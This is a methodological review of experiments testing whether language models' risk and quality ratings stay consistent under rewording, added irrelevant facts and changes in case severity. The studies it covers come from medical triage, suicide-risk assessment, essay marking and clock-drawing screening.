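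"Some difficulty" sounds a little milder than "difficulty", and the researchers concede that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. The filter catches a change in meaning only if it is large enough to change the physicians' decision. But a smaller change should affect a model's answer only when the case is already near the model's own boundary between yes and no. For such changes to explain a 20-point drop, many cases would have to be near that boundary, and most of them would have to cross it in the wrong direction.

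The filtered cases can't show how much more sensitive the models are than physicians, because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians look almost perfectly steady. Before filtering, the physicians' majority answer on home care differed between the original and colourful versions in 59 of 223 cases. Some of these differences are ordinary disagreement, since different physicians read the two versions.

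All five models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current systems may not show drops of the same size. But newer models aren't always more consistent. In the gain-loss experiment, GPT-5 changed its recommendations slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

### Rewording the question instead of the case

A tester can also keep the case the same and reword the instructions. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Typedbench* with models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing any text. In one task, the model gives a customer's support ticket a priority from 0 to 4, using a rule stated in the prompt. A ticket gets up to 2 points for urgency, one more if the customer is angry and one more for a gold or enterprise account. A program builds each ticket from known facts and computes the correct priority, so the test needs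 no panel of experts.

The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the rule before running any model. On the same 500 tickets, the accuracy of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% across the original rule and its paraphrases. Gemma 4 31B, a general language model that had to answer with a single letter, was less accurate, but its accuracy varied less, from 64% to 71%.

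Setting a ticket's priority is a rule-following task, though it resembles a risk rating, and a customer's account type has nothing to do with danger. Another task does require a risk rating, the probability that an email is a phishing attack. On that task, Jev's accuracy stayed above 98% across ordinary paraphrases but fell by 23 points when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" This isn't the exact opposite of asking whether the email is an attack, although the researchers count it as such. Someone who thinks an email is probably genuine could reasonably say both that it isn't an attack and that it isn't safe to trust.

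Some of the other changes in *Typedbench* also do more than reword. For questions with named options, one version replaces every description of an option with the words "An option." This removes information, so a changed answer is not necessarily inconsistent. Another version adds a misleading hint that most tickets have a priority of 1. *Typedbench* also shuffles the options three times for each item, which is a cleaner test because their order has no bearing on the ticket.

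Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions for models that grade other models' answers. One version reads "Is the response understandable?" and another uses the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend" instead. The researchers used five wordings for each kind of judgement and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect). Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with an identical prompt at near-zero temperature. Across the different wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the main results table, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators who used the different wordings had a kappa of 0.80.

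These judges rated qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, not risk, but the experiment is relevant to triage studies that use a judge model to score free-text replies. If the judge's instructions stay fixed, the wording of those instructions can't create a false difference between two versions of a patient's case, though different instructions could still change the error rates for the whole study.

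Subasic and colleagues also found that, at a temperature of 0.7, agreement across five runs of the same prompt was only 0.39, about as low as agreement between different wordings at near-zero temperature.

The instructions can also name a different reader. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant) 24 cases that needed urgent care, such as a suspected joint infection. ChatGPT failed to recommend timely urgent care in 10 cases when the prompt asked it to reply to the patient, in 6 when it was supporting a general physician, and in 3 when it was supporting an orthopaedic surgeon.

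Of the experiments that reword the instructions, this is the closest to real triage. But the researchers ran each prompt only once, so the amount of noise is unknown, and the gap between the patient and surgeon versions is just seven cases. The two versions also asked slightly different questions. The patient version asked about "urgent or non-urgent medical evaluation", while the surgeon version asked whether "urgent escalation" was needed, which could mean something different to someone already treating the patient.

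### Reworded moral dilemmas

Experiments on moral dilemmas use similar rewordings, but the model judges blame or approval instead of risk. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. One model edited the posts, and four models decided who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Third-person retellings changed 27.3%, and first-person versions without the forum's usual language changed 21.3%.

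Edits that added self-criticism or other people's opinions changed 10.8% of verdicts. These additions are a form of evidence, like a relative's reassurance in a triage prompt, so changing a verdict in response may be justified.

Some of the verdict changes after small edits may be real effects, although the researchers conclude that the edits had no more effect than noise, which they put at 8.3%. The noise level for this comparison is probably lower. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. An edit counts as changing the verdict if one run of the edited post differs from the majority of the three original runs, which happens less often by chance. For example, if a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, three runs will not all agree on about 14% of posts, but a new run of the same post will differ from the majority on only about 6%.

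Edits most often changed a model's verdict on posts where its verdicts already varied across repeated runs. The predicted rate of change was 15–25%, depending on the model, for posts with nearly consistent verdicts and 35–55% for posts with very mixed ones. A sample with many borderline cases will therefore make a model look more sensitive to wording than a sample of clear ones.

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 models whether they agreed with a decision in each of 14 ethical dilemmas. They worded the decision four ways: "they should do this", "they should not do this", and two conditionals, roughly "achieve the goal even if it requires this action" and "give up the goal if it requires this action". Disagreeing that someone should not act counted as approving of the action. They ran each wording 30 times and took the difference between the highest and lowest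 approval rates. The average difference was 0.52, where 0 means the approval rate is the same under every wording and 1 means a model always approves under one wording and never under another.

This measure makes models look less consistent than they are. It compares the highest and lowest of four rates, so noise alone makes it larger than zero. A model that approved half the time under every wording would still score about 0.19 on average with 30 runs per wording. More seriously, the conditional wordings are not equivalent to the plain ones. A person can believe that a company should not hide a safety problem to save jobs, and also refuse to give up on saving the jobs, because there may be another way to save them.

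### When the choice of words is evidence

In 2006, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie objected to framing experiments on people. They argued that logically equivalent statements can convey different information, because a listener can learn something from which one the speaker chose. They called this information leakage. A surgeon who mentions that 20% of operations fail may be giving a warning, while one who mentions that 80% succeed may be recommending the operation. A listener who therefore sees more risk in the first statement isn't necessarily being irrational.

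Likelihood ratios can show how strong such a hint might be. Suppose, with invented figures, that advisers use failure wording for 60% of the plans they privately doubt and 20% of the plans they trust, and success wording for the rest. Failure wording then multiplies the odds that the adviser has doubts by 60/20, or 3. If a listener starts with a 25% chance of doubts (odds of 1:3), failure wording raises it to 50%. Success wording multiplies the odds by 40/80, or one half, which lowers the chance to about 14%. Both wordings state the same probability of success, but the adviser's choice between them is evidence about whether the estimate is too hopeful or the adviser has left out a problem.

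Information leakage could justify part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. A user who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not helping may be worried about something they haven't mentioned, and all seven models did rate the loss versions as riskier. But when the researchers told the models to ignore positive or negative phrasing, the risk scores still differed by 0.154 points. Information leakage can't easily justify that remaining difference, because a person given the same instruction would have no reason to read a hint into the phrasing.

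If the wording contains useful hints, the standard form removes them. How much is lost depends on who chose the words. A patient's own phrasing may reveal something about the patient, but a sentence the patient copied from a hospital leaflet reflects the word choice of whoever wrote the leaflet.

Tone can also be informative. "Really" suggests a stronger symptom, and "maybe" suggests that the patient isn't sure about it. This could justify treating a borderline patient slightly differently. It hardly justifies Qwen2.5-32B's loss of about 20 points of accuracy on visits and tests under uncertain wording, since the physicians read the same hedges and their majority answers did not change.

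The objection is strongest for the moral disputes told from another point of view. People who describe their own quarrels may leave out facts that make them look bad, so a careful judge might trust them less than an outside narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also treat point of view as a cue that can change what a model infers about the situation, so some of the 24.3% could be reasonable. But they found nearly as large an effect, 22.5%, when they left the post unedited and moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which gave the model no new information about who was at fault.

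Information leakage can't justify the effects of rewording a rule or a grading instruction. The wording of the priority rule contains no hint about whether a particular customer is angry, and using "clear" instead of "understandable" gives a judge model no information about the answer it is grading. Leakage also can't justify agreeing both that someone should act and that they should not, since no hint could make both true.

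In the experiment by Gökmen and colleagues, the reader's identity is relevant information that could justify different advice. But patients asking on their own may have no doctor to notice a missed emergency, so they most need a clear instruction to get urgent care. The patient prompts produced the most failures to give that instruction.

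## Experiments that make a case more or less severe

Some experiments make the facts of a case better or worse and check whether the risk rating falls or rises accordingly, whereas rewording experiments keep the facts fixed.

### Order tests on bail, forecasts and suicide risk

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran an order test on bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date. They took the records of 1,560 suspects from data collected by the news organisation ProPublica and made ten altered versions of each, some clearly better than the original and some clearly worse. Each altered version changed only one thing, either whether the current charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, or the number of past crimes. The model answered yes, no or undecided to whether each suspect should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one.

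This 5% is hard to compare with other error rates. The 1,560 includes suspects who got bail on their original record and so could not show the error, which lowers the rate. But each suspect had ten altered records, so the others probably had several chances to show it, and this raises the rate. The answer format also hides any reversal too small to change the decision. Fluri and colleagues suggest that errors were rare because each record had only a few features, so a model could apply a simple rule. Several pages of case notes would be a harder test.

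The same researchers also asked for forecasts of quantities that can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record can't get slower, for example, and the number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 each answered 50 such questions, giving forecasts for five years between 2025 and 2040. The violation score is 0 if the forecasts are in the right order and 1 if they are in exactly the reverse order. A score above 0.2 counts as a strong violation, which occurred on 42% of questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 16% for GPT-4. This threshold is lenient, because swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years scores only 0.05. A model could make that mistake on every question without a strong violation.

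Adding one fact to a description gives a cleaner order test. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Shinan-Altman and colleagues that did this with descriptions of people at risk of suicide. When a description included a history of depression or access to weapons, ChatGPT-4 gave higher ratings for the risk of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and death. When it included access to weapons, ChatGPT-3.5 raised only its rating for attempts. Both models pass an order test, which a model fails only if a rating falls. Access to a weapon doesn't obviously affect whether someone has suicidal thoughts, so ChatGPT-3.5's unchanged rating for those may be correct. But a weapon makes an attempt more likely to be fatal, so its rating for death should have risen.

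Weilnhammer and colleagues came close to running an order test on much newer chatbots, using 28 groups of matched psychiatric cases. The 15 chatbots ranked the cases by urgency similarly and mostly in the right order, even though their accuracy in choosing the exact category ranged from 42% to 72%. They differed mainly in where they set the boundaries between categories. Three runs of an identical message gave nearly identical ratings. But the researchers measured the order with rank correlations, which can stay high when a few pairs are reversed. Counting the matched pairs in which the sicker patient got the lower rating would be a stricter test.

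### What the end of a scale does by itself

A model can rank cases correctly and still rate them too close together. To detect this, researchers compare the model's ratings with reference labels at each level of severity. They have to allow for errors caused by the ends of the scale itself.

Suppose a rater on a scale from 1 to 5 is one step too high 20% of the time and one step too low 20% of the time. On a case that deserves a 3, it is wrong 40% of the time, but its average rating is still 3. On a case that deserves a 5, it can't rate too high, so the errors that would have raised its rating leave it at 5. The rater is then wrong only 20% of the time, but its average falls to 4.8. For the same reason, its average on a case that deserves a 1 rises to 1.2. The limits of the scale shift both averages towards the middle, even though the rater has no bias towards middle ratings.

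The table compares it with two other invented raters. One leans upwards, rating 40% of the cases below the top of the scale one step too high. The other compresses the scale, moving 60% of cases at the ends and 30% of cases at 2 and 4 one step towards the middle.

| Correct rating | Random slips: errors (average) | Upward lean: errors (average) | Compression: errors (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
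| 1 | 20% (1.2) | 40% (1.4) | 60% (1.6) |
| 2 | 40% (2.0) | 40% (2.4) | 30% (2.3) |
| 3 | 40% (3.0) | 40% (3.4) | 0% (3.0) |
| 4 | 40% (4.0) | 40% (4.4) | 30% (3.7) |
| 5 | 20% (4.8) | 0% (5.0) | 60% (4.4) |

Random slips and compression both move the average ratings at the two ends towards the middle, so the error rates there are a better way to tell them apart. The rater that leans upwards makes no errors on the worst cases, so a perfect record on emergencies may mean only that a model rates everything high.

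### Clock drawings

The clearest evidence of compression comes from a screening test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained scorer rates the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), so the lowest scores mean the highest risk. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave models 597 of these drawings from a survey of older Americans, with 100 drawings at each score except 0, which had 97.

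GPT-5 gave the correct score to only 35% of the 97 worst drawings, labelled 0, and 22% of the 100 best, labelled 5. Most of its errors were one point towards the middle of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the worst drawings and a 4 to 60 of the best. Its overall error figures imply that it was wrong on about half of the drawings labelled 1 to 4, so it was wrong more often at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Random slips would produce the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet favoured the middle scores more strongly, and Gemini gave a 5 to just 3 of the 100 best drawings. GPT-5 showed the same pattern when it scored 386 drawings from Thai patients.

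The researchers also trained image-recognition models on other drawings from the American survey. These models are a useful control because they scored the same 597 images as GPT-5, against the same labels and on a scale with the same two ends. The best of them made an error towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The ends of the scale can't explain that difference, because they affect both models. However, the trained model had thousands of scored drawings from which to learn how human scorers distinguish a 4 from a 5, while GPT-5 had only a few words describing each score.

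Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. They first showed GPT-5 a set of 30 scored drawings, five for each score. Its accuracy on the best drawings rose from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on the worst rose only from 35% to 41%. To test whether medical language was making the model cautious, they then removed the clinical terms and presented the task as a check of image quality. Accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%, and accuracy on the worst barely changed, at 37%.

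Since neither change removed the pull, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is intrinsic to current models and not a product of the prompt. This seems too strong for the top of the scale, where 30 examples more than doubled the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also argue that GPT-5 can award top scores but tends not to when they are deserved, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings labelled 4 but to only 22 labelled 5. But a model that simply used 5 too rarely would still give more 5s to the best drawings than to the second best. GPT-5 didn't, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish the two groups as the human scorers did. The prompt's descriptions of the two groups, "reasonably accurate" and "accurate depiction", differed little.

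The argument is stronger at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings labelled 0, but to only 2 of the 100 labelled 1. It could distinguish the two groups, but it still scored most of the worst drawings too high. This is the more serious error because the patients who made those drawings most need a follow-up.

### Essays and the pull from noisy labels

Errors in the reference labels can also make a rater look compressed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in essay marking, using a method that works equally well for risk ratings. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their marks averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth.

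These figures combine general harshness with a pull towards the middle. Eleven of the 12 models were harsher than the human markers, and the average model's scores were 88 points too low across all the essays. After correcting for that 88-point gap, the models scored the weakest essays about 150 points too high and the strongest 128 points too low, so the pull towards the middle was roughly even at the two ends.

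Sunkavalli treats even this as an upper bound, because the same human marks were used both to sort the essays and to check the models. An essay can reach the top fifth by being good or by getting a generous marker. Suppose the average mark is 600, and 70% of the variation in marks reflects real differences in quality while the rest is marking error. Essays marked 900 then have an average true quality of about 600 + 0.7 × 300 = 810, and those marked 300 average about 390. A perfect judge would appear to mark the first group 90 points too low and the second 90 too high.

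A second human mark for each essay solves this problem. Sunkavalli used four sets of American school essays in which two trained raters had marked each essay independently. Sorting the essays by the first rater's marks made it possible to compare the models with the second rater, whose errors were unrelated to the sorting. A perfect judge's marks would match the second rater's on average at every level.

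By this measure, all 11 models that marked the American essays compressed the scale on two of the four sets, while the two human raters, compared in the same way, did not. The models showed no compression on a third set and spread the marks out on the fourth, which was made up of long narratives. Compression therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a tester who finds it on one kind of case can't assume it on another.

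Differences in overall harshness were more consistent. The two human raters' average marks differed by at most 1% of the scale on each of the four sets, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15–33% of the scale. On the Brazilian essays this gap was 219 points, even though all 12 models matched the human ranking about equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average mark was 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. As with the psychiatric chatbots, models that rank cases similarly can use very different parts of the scale.

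Noisy labels affect triage studies in the same way. "Emergency" is the highest triage level, so a wrong "emergency" label is always too high. If 10 of 100 cases with that label only need to see a doctor within two days, a perfect rater will appear to under-triage 10% of emergencies.

Scoring mistakes especially affect rare labels. Only 97 of the roughly 12,700 clock drawings in the test data had a score of 0. If the scorers had mistakenly given a 0 to 30 drawings that deserved a 1, almost a third of the drawings scored 0 would be mislabeled. Comparing the language models with trained image models partly protects against this problem, since both were evaluated against the same labels.

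### Suicide risk: ratings and replies

In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that chatbots match expert judgement adequately at the extremes of suicide risk but fail to distinguish the levels in between. Yet in some of the studies they reviewed, chatbots underrated the most acute cases. This apparent conflict arises partly because some of the studies measured risk ratings and others measured only whether a chatbot replied.

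The finding about the extremes comes mainly from a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, who sent each of 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots 100 times. Clinicians had graded each question by how much harm a direct answer might do. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three declined the very-high-risk ones. The rates of direct answers to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ reliably from the rate for very-low-risk ones.

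The clinicians graded the danger of answering each question, not the danger to the person asking it, so none of this is a rating of a person's risk. Someone in crisis who asks for help should get a direct answer, however high their own risk. A chatbot could therefore handle all 30 questions perfectly and still be unable to tell which of two patients is in more danger.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 questions to five newer models, through both the public websites and the interfaces that developers use to connect their own software to a model. The table gives the share of direct answers, averaged over the five models.

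| Risk of answering | Developer interface | Public website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 100% | 99% |
| Low | 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 87% | 71% |
| High | 80% | 48% |
| Very high | 25% | 5% |

Here the rate does differ between the intermediate levels, falling as the risk rises. Each level has only four to ten questions, and the answers varied widely between questions at the same level. With so few questions, the earlier failure to find a reliable difference was weak evidence that the chatbots treated the levels alike. The model that classified the replies was given each question's risk level, which could have influenced its classifications, but they agreed 96% of the time with those of human coders who did not know the level.

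The gap between the two columns is another reason not to treat reply rates as ratings, because a question is equally dangerous whichever way it reaches the model. Cantor and colleagues attribute much of the gap to safeguards that companies add to their websites, such as filters and standard crisis messages. A low reply rate may reflect these safeguards rather than the model's judgement of risk.

Lauderdale and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini descriptions of four fictional veterans and asked them to rate each veteran's short-term suicide risk from 1 to 9. Each model rated each veteran ten times, and the researchers compared the results with ratings from 42 mental health professionals. The models averaged 8.2 for the veteran in most danger and 7.6 for the one in least danger, while the professionals averaged 8.7 and 5.8.

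The shortfall at the top, which makes the ratings look compressed from both ends, comes from one old model, ChatGPT-3.5. Its 40 ratings across all four veterans had an average of 7.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the ratings were whole numbers, they must have been 38 sevens and two eights. The other two models' average for the veteran in most danger is 8.7 or 8.8, the same as the professionals'.

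ChatGPT-4o and Gemini overrated the least acute case, though they did not underrate the most acute one. Without ChatGPT-3.5, the average rating for the veteran in least danger rises to 7.8 or 7.9, about two points above the professionals' rating. The study can't show how the models rate the bottom of the scale, because even this veteran was at intermediate short-term risk.

Other studies in the review also found that early models underrated risk. Levkovich and Elyoseph found that ChatGPT-3.5 gave lower estimates of suicide risk than professionals did. ChatGPT-4's estimates were similar to the professionals' for suicide attempts and higher for suicidal thoughts.

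### Three triage studies that disagree about emergencies

Three studies from 2026 break down newer models' triage errors by urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues had the chatbots choose an urgency level themselves. In the other two studies, doctors read the chatbots' free-text replies and assigned the level.

The psychiatric chatbots chose the correct urgency level for 94% of emergencies, 52% of cases that needed an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, 20% of those that needed one within a week, and 46% of routine cases. Of the 786 errors, 763 were too urgent, which shows an upward bias rather than compression. The chatbots underrated 23 of the 415 emergencies, each by one level.

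Some of the chatbots' success on emergencies comes from their tendency to over-triage. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more at the other levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested simple rules that shifted each chatbot's categories without changing the order of the cases. These rules improved accuracy without causing the chatbots to miss more emergencies, so at least part of the over-triage wasn't needed to catch them. The researchers checked the rules on newly written messages about the same cases, so the rules might work less well on new patients.

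Noisy labels can explain only part of the low accuracy at the two intermediate urgency levels. The clinicians agreed less often about these levels than about routine cases and emergencies. But when the researchers kept only the cases with a clear consensus, accuracy was still lowest for patients who needed an assessment within a week.

Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, found a similar pattern. They described 20 fictional cancer patients to ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenEvidence, a medical information service for clinicians, and asked whether each could stay at home. All three systems recommended same-day care for all 12 urgent cases, but they gave the correct advice in only 5 of 15 replies about intermediate cases and 4 of 9 about mild ones. Most of the errors were too cautious. The four that were not cautious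 enough all left out a planned follow-up within a day or so.

A perfect score on 12 urgent cases is limited evidence that a system rarely misses such cases. A system that missed 10% of them would still catch all 12 about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Testing three systems on the same 12 cases provides less evidence than 36 separate cases would, because a case that is easy for one system is likely to be easy for the others.

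The third study found the most errors among emergencies. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, sent three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of which described emergencies. Two respiratory physicians compared the advice with a range of acceptable urgency levels for each question. The table shows how often the advice fell outside that range or gave no clear level.

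| Model | Emergencies | Less urgent questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8 of 50 (16%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 of 50 (28%) | 13 of 100 (13%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Emergencies had twice as many errors, whereas random slips would produce fewer there, so emergencies' position at the end of the scale can't explain this result. However, the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. Many of the less urgent questions asked for general information, for which staying at home is an easy answer to get right. The range of acceptable answers can also extend in both directions for a moderate problem, but only downwards for an emergency.

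The rate of under-triage is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues report that the advice for emergencies was not urgent enough in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's replies, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of Grok's. Even after allowing for replies with no clear recommendation, two or three emergency replies per model are unaccounted for. They can't have been too urgent, so the true rates may be higher.

How the patients' messages were written may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to choose the level. Two-thirds of the respiratory questions came from public patient inquiries, and the prompt asked for a clear and concise answer but not for a level of urgency. Leaving out the triage categories does not seem to cause missed emergencies on its own. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed them and asked for a one-sentence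 recommendation that included timing, the chatbots still recognised 96% of emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of the emergencies in a separate test, even though that test used a nearly identical four-level scale.

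## Experiments that add mixed, irrelevant or repeated evidence

Making a case strictly better or worse tests only part of how a model handles evidence. Real cases also contain facts that are irrelevant to the risk, conflict with one another or appear more than once. A tester can add any of these to a case, but how the model should respond depends on which kind is added.

| Fact added to a depressed patient's case | Correct response |
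| --- | --- |
| Irrelevant, such as eye colour | The rating stays the same |
| Risk-lowering, such as a supportive family | The rating falls |
| Contradictory, such as a pharmacy record showing that the patient never collected the medicine they say they take | The rating moves, and moves further the more reliable the record is |
| Repeated, such as a symptom in a second letter that copies the first | The rating stays the same |

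Facts can also have opposite effects on risk without contradicting each other, as when a patient has both a supportive family and a recent suicide attempt. The rating should then fall between the ratings the patient would get with each fact alone, regardless of which fact is presented first.

### Irrelevant facts about psychiatric patients

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether irrelevant facts change how language models rate a psychiatric patient's risk of hospitalisation. They generated 50 synthetic patients, each with 15 features they considered clinically relevant, such as age, diagnosis, hours of sleep and score on a depression scale. They then added up to 50 irrelevant facts, such as eye colour, pet preference and favourite season, in random batches of five, which gave 11 versions of each patient. Four models rated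 every version five times under each of four prompts, producing 44,000 ratings.

The neutral prompt asked only for a numerical risk score. The logical prompt asked for formal causal reasoning, the human impact prompt stressed the personal consequences for the patient, and the clinical judgement prompt gave the model the role of an expert. All four told the model to leave out baseline risk, so the score is not a probability of hospitalisation.

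The researchers measured instability as

Δ = |r̄(with added facts) − r̄(original)|

where each r̄ is the average of five ratings of the same patient by the same model under the same prompt. They then tested whether Δ grew as they added more batches. The table gives the p-value for each upward trend. A small p-value means that such a strong trend would rarely appear by chance.

| Model | Neutral | Logical | Human impact | Clinical judgement |
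| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.673 | 0.005 | 0.954 |

Because they ran many tests, Panda and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of about 0.004. Only 8 of the 16 trends meet it, although the paper's abstract reports a significant increase for all models and prompts. Claude's p-value of 0.999 is also odd. The researchers describe a one-sided test for an upward trend, where a value this high means that instability clearly fell as the irrelevant facts accumulated.

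In all four models, the first five irrelevant facts increased instability more than any later batch did. Panda and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to the first irrelevant information they receive, and that most real clinical records may already contain enough irrelevant information to make ratings unreliable.

### How repeat noise produces the same jump

Random variation between repeated ratings could produce this jump even if the models ignored every added fact. An absolute difference can't be negative, so random variation makes its average larger than zero. If single ratings of a fixed prompt have a standard deviation of σ, the average of five has a standard deviation of σ/√5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/5), or about 0.63σ. The average absolute value of a normally distributed difference with mean zero is about 0.8 times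 its standard deviation, so noise alone gives an expected instability of about 0.5σ.

Suppose a model's ratings of an unchanged patient have a standard deviation of 4 points. Its instability would be about 2 points after each batch of added facts, whether the first or the tenth. With no added facts, instability is zero by definition, because the formula compares the original average with itself. A graph of instability would therefore jump at the first batch and stay flat afterwards.

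Panda and colleagues don't correct for the instability that noise produces by itself. They could have measured it by collecting a second set of five ratings for each original patient.

Even if the added facts did affect the ratings, the first batch need not have a stronger effect than later ones. If each batch moves the rating up or down at random, the moves partly cancel, and the typical total change grows with the square root of the number of batches. It would be 1 unit after one batch, 1.41 after two and 1.73 after three, so the largest increase would again come with the first batch.

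Some of the "irrelevant" facts may also bear on the patient's health, including those about exercise, binge-watching television, relationship status, skipping breakfast, daily water intake and religion. A psychiatrist could reasonably worry more about a depressed patient who never exercises. If only these six facts matter, a random batch of five has a 49% chance of containing at least one.

The logical and clinical judgement prompts also required the facts' contributions to add up exactly to the score, which encourages the model to put a number on every fact. Some replies subtracted 0.2 for liking vegetables or added 0.5 for having a driving licence, with the explanation that the licence was a "potential barrier to accessing care". A model asked only for a total might have ignored both facts. But this requirement can't fully explain the instability, because both prompts had it, and average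 instability was highest under the logical prompt and lowest under the clinical judgement prompt.

The upward trends are better evidence than the first jump that the added facts affected the ratings. Constant noise produces the same instability with 5 added facts as with 50, so it can't explain why GPT-4o mini's instability kept rising under every prompt. Either the added facts shifted its average ratings or they made its ratings vary more from run to run. The same holds for Llama under three prompts and Claude under one. It is unknown how much of any shift was a mistake, because some of the facts may matter and Δ doesn't show whether a rating went up or down.

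### Few direct tests of dilution

Irrelevant facts sometimes move people's confident judgements towards the middle. Panda and colleagues' measure is unsigned, so it can't show whether a shift is in that direction. Few studies have directly tested for this effect in current models, and the closest experiments measure accuracy or some other judgement instead of a risk rating.

Most of these experiments find small effects. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave irrelevant context to models that judge whether requests and replies are safe, and the accuracy of most judges hardly changed. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model had to find errors in an answer by comparing it with a source document. Placing the source among 2 to 10 irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Neither result rules out dilution, because irrelevant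 text could lower a judge's confidence that a request is unsafe from 95% to 70% without changing its verdict.

*When to Stop Asking* (2026) tests whether models think a medical case contains enough information to decide. Adding a relevant fact made five models more inclined to treat the case as decidable. Adding irrelevant text of the same length, about eight tokens on average, made all five less inclined when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning greatly reduced this effect, though some of it remained in Claude Opus 4.5 when irrelevant text made the case two or four times as long. The effect resembles dilution, but a model can become less sure that it has enough information without changing its estimate of the danger.

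*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) also reports a sharp first drop, with the first few distracting documents in a long text causing most of the loss in accuracy. Random variation between repeated runs is a less likely explanation here, because it can raise accuracy as easily as lower it. But these documents were misleading, so the result doesn't show what harmless details would do.

Arithmetic problems provide indirect evidence on whether models average what they are told. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly nine models preferred each possible answer, showed them a proposed answer and measured the preferences again. The models kept only 20–65% of their original log-odds, whereas a Bayesian would keep them in full and add the new evidence.

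This could make weak supporting evidence lower a model's confidence, as it does for an averager. Suppose a model is 90% sure of something, which is odds of 9:1, and keeps half of its log-odds when new evidence arrives. The odds fall to 3:1. If the new evidence supports the same view with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to 4.5:1, or 82%. It is still unclear whether models treat facts about a patient the way they treat a proposed answer to a sum.

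### Reassuring and conflicting evidence

There is also little evidence on protective factors, which are facts that lower the risk. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) found that language models often classify people at moderate risk of suicide as high-risk, and attributes this to a failure to consider protective factors. But the models would make the same errors if they tended to rate everything too high, as the psychiatric chatbots did. To distinguish between the two explanations, a tester would have to add a protective factor to a case and see whether the rating falls.

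A fact can also sound reassuring without lowering the risk in question. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that normal laboratory results could stop ChatGPT Health from showing a crisis message.

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "contradictory evidence", tested GPT-4o on pairs of intensive-care patients with similar measurements, where only one patient in each pair had a given disease. The model was right about roughly 68% of individual patients, but it was right about both patients in only 37% of pairs. If its errors had been unrelated, it would have been right about both in about 46% of pairs (0.68²). The shortfall suggests that the model tended to give similar patients the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them. The test doesn't show how the model weighs conflicting facts about one patient.

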